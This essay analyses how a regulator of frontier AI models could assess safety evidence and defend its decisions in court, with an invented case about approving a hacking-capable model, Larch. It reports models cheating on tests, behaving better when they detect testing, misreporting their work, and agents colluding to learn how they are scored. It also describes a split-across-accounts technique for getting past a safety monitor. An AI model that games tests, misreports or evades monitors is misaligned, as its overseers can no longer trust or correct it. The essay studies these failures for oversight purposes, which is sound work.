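In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to public release. A model must now pass a safety review before staff use it in ordinary work, and another before release. According to 日本時事新聞,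 OpenAI may stop training or hold the model back if the evidence falls short of its standard. OpenAI writes the argument, sets the standard and decides whether the argument meets it, so the process has no independent decision-maker.

A developer can also complete a safety case without properly examining the risks. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, shortly after its manufacturer completed a safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case left over 40% of the hazards open. An AI regulator should probably pay someone to challenge the developer's argument, and put the challenge and its own response in the record.

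### Tests that models recognise

Some models can now detect when they are being tested. For its latest system card, Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated conversations. In 43% of the transcripts, an AI judge found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card omits how the model's behaviour changed and by how much.

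A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment. Still, if Fable 5.2 also behaves better when it works out for itself that it is being tested, ordinary test results will make it look safer than it is.

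Agents may also try to find out how a test works. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR examined the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. An agent with that information can optimize for the score instead of the task, so the developer should state in the file what the agents could have discovered about the scoring.

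Results also depend on the choice of test. Gray Swan found the same cheating rate, 4.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). On an unfinished benchmark that peralice helped build, the rates were about 10% and 30%, respectively. Both results may be correct, because the tests encourage cheating in different ways. A regulator that cited only one result would have to explain why that test better reflects how customers will use the model.

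Cheating can distort capability scores even more. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1%. Stern warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning, but this finding is weak because each model tried each exercise only once per set of instructions.

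If a model failed a hacking test by scoring too high, its developer might argue from these numbers that the score overstated the model's ability. That would be a good argument if the model had looked up the answers, because attackers usually cannot look up how to break into a new target, but not if it had broken into the system that ran the test, since that is itself hacking.

The regulator must discuss these problems in its decision, because much of this research is public and the losing side will cite it. EPA found in the ozone case that noticing a problem is not enough, so the regulator should also say which way each flaw probably biases the results and whether correcting it would change the decision. It should tell applicants in advance which tests it will discount, because the e-cigarette ruling gives them little protection against changing demands.

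Adding more tests will not always help. The leaded petrol ruling let the EPA combine several inconclusive studies, but that reasoning depends on the studies having different weaknesses. If a model can tell it is being tested in all ten of its safety tests, their agreement proves very little. The regulator would do better to add another kind of evidence, such as records of how the model behaved with a small group of real users.

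### When AI grades the evidence

Officials could not read all the evidence themselves. Gray Swan's competition figures alone cover 5.7 million attempts to break safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and treated the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. In a similar review, NIST had people check every case of successful cheating it reported, but also warned that its AI tool might have missed others.

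Before relying on such a tool, the regulator would have to measure how often it misses cheating and how often it flags honest runs. Suppose the tool flagged 200 of 10,000 runs as cheating, and human reviewers found that it missed 20% of cheating runs and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. The number of cheating runs, c, would satisfy 0.8c + 0.01(10,000 − c) = 200, which gives about 127. About half of the flags would be wrong, even though the tool had classified 99% of honest runs correctly.

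The people checking the tool can also be wrong. When peralice first read the runs that an AI grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed to have a bug, but the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Asking the model whether it did anything wrong is also unreliable. UK AISI found that all five models it tested had cheated, and when asked afterwards, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Checkers should therefore look at what the model did, not just at its description.

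The regulator may be unable to explain why its tool gave a particular grade, which creates a legal difficulty. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* points out that the reason an AI model gives may not be its actual reason, and compares this to pretext. It also argues that courts should tolerate this less from AI than from human officials, whose minds are just as hard to inspect, because agencies can choose not to use AI. That argument is less persuasive when most of the evidence would otherwise go unread.

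Orbea and Froude draw a more workable distinction in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*. They suggest that courts should worry less when an agency's experts use AI to summarise documents or find facts, and more when AI does substantive analysis. They also want closer scrutiny where safety is at stake or Congress has left the agency broad discretion, and both conditions would probably apply to a regulator of frontier models. But even a summary can do harm if, for example, it omits the only run in which the model tried to copy its own weights.

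*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that when an agency uses AI, the record should include a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their tools properly. This approach suits a tool that counts failures across thousands of runs, because its error rate matters more than its reasons for any single grade. It works much less well when a decision depends on three alarming runs, so an official should read those runs and explain in the written decision what they prove.

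The regulator should also save the tool's original output. If it reran the tool during a lawsuit to get a fuller explanation, that explanation would be a post-hoc rationalisation, perhaps from a newer version that had played no part in the decision. The regulator should avoid using an applicant's model to assess that applicant's evidence. Anthropic's risk report includes a review by Claude, which may well find mistakes, but a court could hardly treat it as independent.

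A developer also needs some way to check the grades. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas ruled that Houston teachers could go to trial on their claim that the school district had violated their right to due process. The district could dismiss teachers over scores that came from a private company's secret formula, and the teachers had no meaningful way to verify those scores. An AI developer could make a similar complaint if a regulator withdrew approval of its model because of grades the developer could not reproduce.

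### Secret evidence

Much of the file would be commercially valuable. Competitors could use the training methods and safeguard designs, and criminals could use the records of successful attacks. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that safety data a pesticide company had given to the EPA could be property protected by the Constitution. The government might owe compensation if it had promised to keep the data secret and then disclosed it, but not if the law had warned the company in advance that the data could be disclosed. An AI statute should therefore specify from the start what the regulator will publish.

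A court can read trade secrets under seal, and the developer already knows its own. Government secrets are harder to handle, because the developer may not know what it has to answer. The classified cyber benchmarks are one example. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports another: the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it.

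The most useful precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a case about wind farms in Oregon. Ralls bought the projects in March 2012 and only afterwards told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks. The company answered the committee's questions and argued its side. That September the President ordered it to sell, though nobody had told it what evidence the government was relying on.

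The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have been able to see and answer the unclassified evidence. Letting Ralls present its case was not enough, because the company could not address concerns it didn't know about. The court rejected the government's argument that Ralls had taken this risk by not seeking clearance before it bought, because Ralls already owned the projects under state law. But the court did not require the government to reveal classified evidence, and it did not decide whether the projects were dangerous. The parties settled in 2015.

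*Ralls* would help a developer most if the regulator withdrew an approval, since courts generally treat an existing licence as property. An applicant usually has no constitutional right to a licence it does not yet have, unless the statute requires officials to grant one to anybody who meets fixed conditions. A test as open as "unreasonable risk" would probably leave officials too much discretion to create such a right. Congress would therefore have to write into the statute a right for applicants to see and answer the evidence.

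Even then, the developer might see only a summary of a classified test. One solution would be to let a few of its engineers obtain security clearances and examine the classified results. Another is Britain's system, in which a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party, but normally cannot discuss that evidence with them. For a disputed AI test, the advocate would also need a cleared technical expert, since a lawyer alone might not notice if the model had found the answers online.

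## An approval decision taken to court, worked through

No US agency has decided an application to release a frontier model. The agency, statute, model, test results and lawsuits in this section are therefore invented, but the court rulings cited are real.

Suppose Congress creates a Frontier Model Agency. It may approve a model only if substantial evidence shows that releasing it poses no unreasonable risk to the public. The developer must supply the evidence. The agency weighs benefits as well as harms, as the EPA does with pesticides, and it can attach conditions to an approval or suspend one.

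A developer applies to release Larch, a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Larch has safeguards to block requests for help with breaking into other people's computers. The record contains three outside reports:

- The trials team sent Larch 3,000 requests for help with network attacks, and the safeguards blocked them all. The team recommends approval.
- The capability team switched the safeguards off and used Larch to attack a realistic test network. Nobody broke in with fewer than 40 answered requests. The team also staged 200 attacks to test the developer's account monitor, which cuts off users who keep asking for such help. The monitor stopped 194 before the fortieth answer. This team recommends approval too.
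- A dissenting evaluator recommends refusal. She points out that the trials team used only 300 scenarios, reworded ten ways each, and never changed tactics after a refusal. Real attackers would, and anyone who found a way past the safeguards could reuse it and share it.

The record also shows that 30 hospitals used a trial version of Larch to repair flaws in their own systems. Ten of them had no security staff and could not pass the developer's vetting for trusted customers.

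### What 3,000 clean trials prove

With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 5% is about −3. For Larch's 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1%.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) puts the number of clean trials needed to rule out a 0.1% rate at about 2,995, so the trials team ran just enough.

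Multiplying the bound by the number of requests shows what it means in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does the same with estimated failure rates. If people sent Larch 10 million comparable requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. That is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the team would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

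The bound depends on two assumptions, and the dissenting evaluator disputes both. One is that the trials were independent. If Larch refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the other nine. Kaur gives a standard rough correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ measures how closely their results match, with 1 meaning they always match. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as about 1,580 independent trials, and the bound rises to 19,000 failures a day. If ρ is 1, they count as only 300, and the bound is 100,000 a day. Since every result was the same, the agency cannot estimate ρ from this run and must choose a value and defend it.

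The other assumption is that attackers are no better than the testers, since the bound covers only requests like those in the test. Asking an expert to adapt to each refusal makes the test more realistic, but Kaur counts the expert's whole campaign as a single trial, however many requests it includes. That one trial can still be strong evidence. If the expert would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. To estimate the 90% figure, the agency would need to see the expert attack models already known to be unsafe.

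The agency also needs exact counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that a reported 0% with no stated denominator or rounding rule may not mean zero failures. For example, 14 failures in 3,000 trials would round to 0%.

The record should also state whether the team ever restarted its count. Suppose the true failure rate were 0.1%, and the developer made a useless fix after each failure and restarted the count. Each run of 3,000 tests would have a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance of at least one clean run in ten would be about 40%. The agency could prevent this by setting a stopping rule in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes one, with a bound that stays valid however often the testers check it.

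### Two decisions on the same record

Here is a decision that a busy agency might issue:

> The agency has reviewed the application for Larch. Testing was satisfactory, and two outside teams support release. The agency finds no unreasonable risk and approves the application.

And here is a fuller one:

> The agency approves Larch for 90 days, through the developer's own service and on the conditions below, and will then decide on full release. The safeguards blocked all 3,000 test requests. If the trials were independent, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, which would still allow 10,000 failures a day at full release. Because the team used only 300 scenarios, the agency assumes that the rate could be 1%, or 100,000 failures a day, and it does not accept that risk. The dissenting evaluator warns that attackers will adapt, and will reuse and share what works. The agency agrees, so it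 does not rely on the trials alone. Nobody broke into the test network with fewer than 40 answered requests, and the account monitor stopped 97% of staged attacks before that point. Some attackers may still succeed, but the agency accepts this risk on a small scale because hospitals have used Larch to repair their systems. It considered approving Larch for vetted customers only, but a third of the trial hospitals could not pass the vetting. The developer must keep requests for help with network attacks below 100,000 a day, and outside reviewers must check a random 1,000 of these requests each day. The developer must also report any new way past the safeguards within 24 hours, and must not publish the model's weights.

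The first condition limits failures to 1,000 a day, even at a 1% failure rate. Under the second, the agency would have 90,000 checked requests by the end of the period. If none had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.0033%, or roughly 330 failures a day at full release. This would be better evidence than the trials because the requests would come from real users, although reviewers can miss failures and skilled attackers might wait for the full release.

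### How a court would treat them

A court would probably set aside the short decision. In *T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell, Georgia* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a city's refusal to permit a phone mast. The statute required "substantial evidence" for a refusal, and the Court held that this implied a duty to give reasons, because judges cannot otherwise tell whether the evidence supports the decision. The reasons "need not be elaborate or even sophisticated", only clear enough to review, so brevity alone would not make the decision unlawful. The same duty should apply to an approval if the statute requires substantial evidence for that too. This would fill a gap in the APA, which does not require reasons when an agency grants an application informally.

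The short decision gives a reason but does not explain what the trials proved or why the dissenting evaluator was wrong. The closest real example is the nuclear waste case, *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2012). The NRC had relied on the fact that past leaks from storage pools did little harm. The court said the NRC had to rule out the possibility that those leaks were harmless because of local conditions "or even sheer luck". Larch's trials might similarly have been clean because the testers were unimaginative. The court also rejected the NRC's reliance on its own inspections, which amounted to a promise that nothing would leak because the NRC was "on duty". That case concerned a duty to study environmental effects, so it could guide a court reviewing this decision but would not bind it.

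The agency's lawyers would cite *Baltimore Gas* and ask the court to defer to the agency's technical judgement. They could add that courts uphold badly written decisions if they can follow the agency's reasoning. But here a judge would have to guess what the agency thought of the dissent, and the lawyers could not supply that reasoning themselves.

A court would probably uphold the fuller decision, because it states the uncertainty, answers the dissent and explains why the agency chose a middle course. The D.C. Circuit likewise upheld the NRC's fuller study of waste storage in *State of New York v. NRC* (2016). But the fuller decision is not necessarily correct, and a court might also uphold a well-reasoned refusal on the same record.

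### The developer challenges a refusal

Suppose the agency had refused the application because the trials could not rule out a 1% failure rate and the testers had not adapted. The developer sues, arguing that nobody found a failure and that two of the three reports favoured release. Both arguments would probably fail. The developer had to prove that Larch was safe enough, and the agency may prefer one evaluator to two if it explains why.

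The developer would do better to argue that the agency ignored the option of a limited release. If the agency did not discuss that option in its refusal letter, a court would probably send the case back, as happened when NHTSA ignored the option of requiring airbags.

In a good refusal, the agency would also tell the developer how much more evidence it needs. Kaur shows how to calculate this. Suppose the agency would accept a failure rate of 0.05% but not 0.1%, and at first thinks the two equally likely. After 3,000 clean trials, the chance that the worse rate is the true one falls from 50% to about 18%. If the agency considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, it needs that chance to fall to about 1%, which takes 9,204 clean trials in total. The developer could plan for that number, and a court could check it. But the trials would have to be independent and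 realistic, so 9,204 rewordings of the same 300 scenarios would not be enough.

The agency must also give its reasons promptly. In the phone mast case, the city sent T-Mobile a refusal without reasons and published detailed minutes 26 days later, leaving the company four days to sue. The Supreme Court held that the reasons had to be available at essentially the same time as the refusal. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts saw no harm in the delay, because T-Mobile had attended the hearing and arranged its own transcript, and he noted that such a delay might still count as harmless error. A developer that had not seen the agency's experts discuss its model could argue more strongly that a delay had harmed it.

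### A hospital group challenges the approval

Suppose the agency issues the fuller decision and an association of hospitals sues. The association could probably establish standing if criminals had already used an earlier version of Larch to attack some of its members. Associations can sue on their members' behalf, as environmental groups did over a different weedkiller in the Ninth Circuit case *National Family Farm Coalition v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020).

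The association's strongest challenge is to the account monitor, which missed 6 of 200 staged attacks, or 3%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried with 23 accounts would have about an even chance of getting past it at least once. The agency admitted that some attackers might succeed, but it did not estimate how many or how much damage they would do. In the nuclear waste case, the D.C. Circuit said the NRC had to consider both the probability of a fire and its consequences. A court might find the same gap here, so the agency should have estimated the damage from a typical break-in and the number of break-ins it expected over 90 days.

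The association could also argue that the conditions will not work. The judges in the Ninth Circuit's dicamba case noted that the instructions for use ran to forty pages. Two Purdue University specialists had calculated that, even under an earlier, less restrictive version, wind and other weather left a farmer near the university only 47 hours in June 2018 to spray legally. The cap on Larch has a similar weakness. To keep attack requests below 100,000 a day, the developer must recognise them, and attackers will disguise them. The agency needs evidence in the record that the developer can count these requests accurately.

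The court may refuse to hear any argument the association did not first make to the agency. The D.C. Circuit refused to consider the effect of nuclear waste on property values because the challengers had not properly raised it with the NRC. This rule would be unfair if the agency decided the application in private, so Congress should give outsiders a short period to comment on a public version of the file.

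If the association suspected improper influence, it could also request the agency's emails under freedom of information law, and these might help it show bad faith. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued for Records Detailing Role of Former Industry Lobbyists* (2026) describes a lawsuit seeking records about the latest approval of dicamba.

If the agency's only error was failing to estimate the damage, a court might leave the approval in force while the agency corrected its explanation, because hospitals would already be using Larch and the approval would soon expire anyway. The court would be more likely to cancel the approval if the agency had ignored evidence that the monitor did not work.

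### A new way past the safeguards

Forty days after the approval, while the association's lawsuit is pending, a researcher finds a way past the safeguards. She splits an attack into harmless-looking requests and sends them from several accounts. The technique works in 70 of 100 attempts. The monitor stops none of them, because she requests little through any one account.

In court, the agency's lawyer argues that the approval is still reasonable because other companies' models already give attackers the same help. That may be true and might have been a good reason to approve Larch, but the agency did not give that reason. Under *Regents*, the lawyer can explain more fully how the agency interpreted the 200 staged attacks but cannot add a new reason for the approval.

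The association also cannot rely on the new discovery alone, because the court will judge the approval on what the agency knew at the time. But the dissenting evaluator had warned that attackers would adapt. The association can argue that using several accounts was an obvious way to adapt, and that the agency should have tested the monitor against it.

The agency could instead make a new decision. It could collect evidence about the other models, hear from the developer and confirm the approval for the lawyer's reason, or it could tighten the conditions or withdraw the approval. It could ask the court to send the case back while it does this. A new decision might end the lawsuit without a ruling. The groups that opposed dicamba first sued over the 2016 approval, but the court dismissed that case as moot, and they had to sue again over the 2018 decision.

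The statute should make clear when the agency may reopen an approval. One of the NRC's rules on nuclear licences, *§ 110.52 Revocation, suspension, and modification*, offers a simple model. It lets the NRC suspend a licence for any condition that would have justified refusing it. For Larch, the agency would ask whether it would have granted the approval if it had known that the monitor could not detect attacks spread over several accounts. It probably would not have, because it relied on the monitor to answer the dissent.

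### An urgent suspension in two pages

The agency may not have time to write a long decision while attackers are using the technique. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) has an exception for urgent safety cases that lets the agency suspend the approval before hearing from the developer, but the agency still has to give reasons.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) showed how short those reasons can be when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the type's second fatal crash. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) takes up two pages of the Federal Register. The agency could use the same structure for Larch:

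| Part of the order | Boeing 737 MAX | Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The FAA's power to issue immediate orders in an aviation emergency | The agency's power to suspend an approval |
| Scope | No flights, but aircraft in the air may land and empty ones may fly to a base for repair | No public access, but the developer may use Larch to test a repair |
| Findings | Two crashes had killed 346 people, and the two models covered shared nearly identical designs | The technique worked in 70 of 100 attempts, and agency staff have reproduced it |
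| Why act now | New wreckage and satellite data suggested that the crashes might share a cause | The approval relied on the account monitor, which did not stop the technique |
| What happens next | The FAA will investigate, and lift the order when the emergency ends | The agency will hear the developer within 10 days, and lift the order when new tests show that the monitor stops the technique |
| Review | An appeals court, within 60 days | The same |

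The FAA found only "some similarities" that needed investigation, and explained what evidence had arrived that day. It did not claim to know why the aircraft had crashed. A court would probably accept equally modest findings about Larch, since the agency would have a tested technique and a clear link to the reason for its approval. The agency should add a sentence explaining that just blocking requests about network attacks would not have been enough, because the technique disguises those requests and a block would miss them.

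Two pages can justify an emergency measure but are less convincing as grounds for a long one. The 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months, until the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) replaced the ban with a requirement to correct the aircraft before they flew again. Airlines also had to train their pilots. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would expire much sooner unless officials justified them again, and a suspension of Larch should have a similar time limit.

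When the developer repairs the monitor, the agency will need new evidence before it restores the approval. The earlier result of 194 out of 200 came from the old monitor, so the capability team should repeat its staged attacks, this time with several accounts. The 3,000 trials still apply if the developer has not changed the safeguards they tested, but they did not include this technique.
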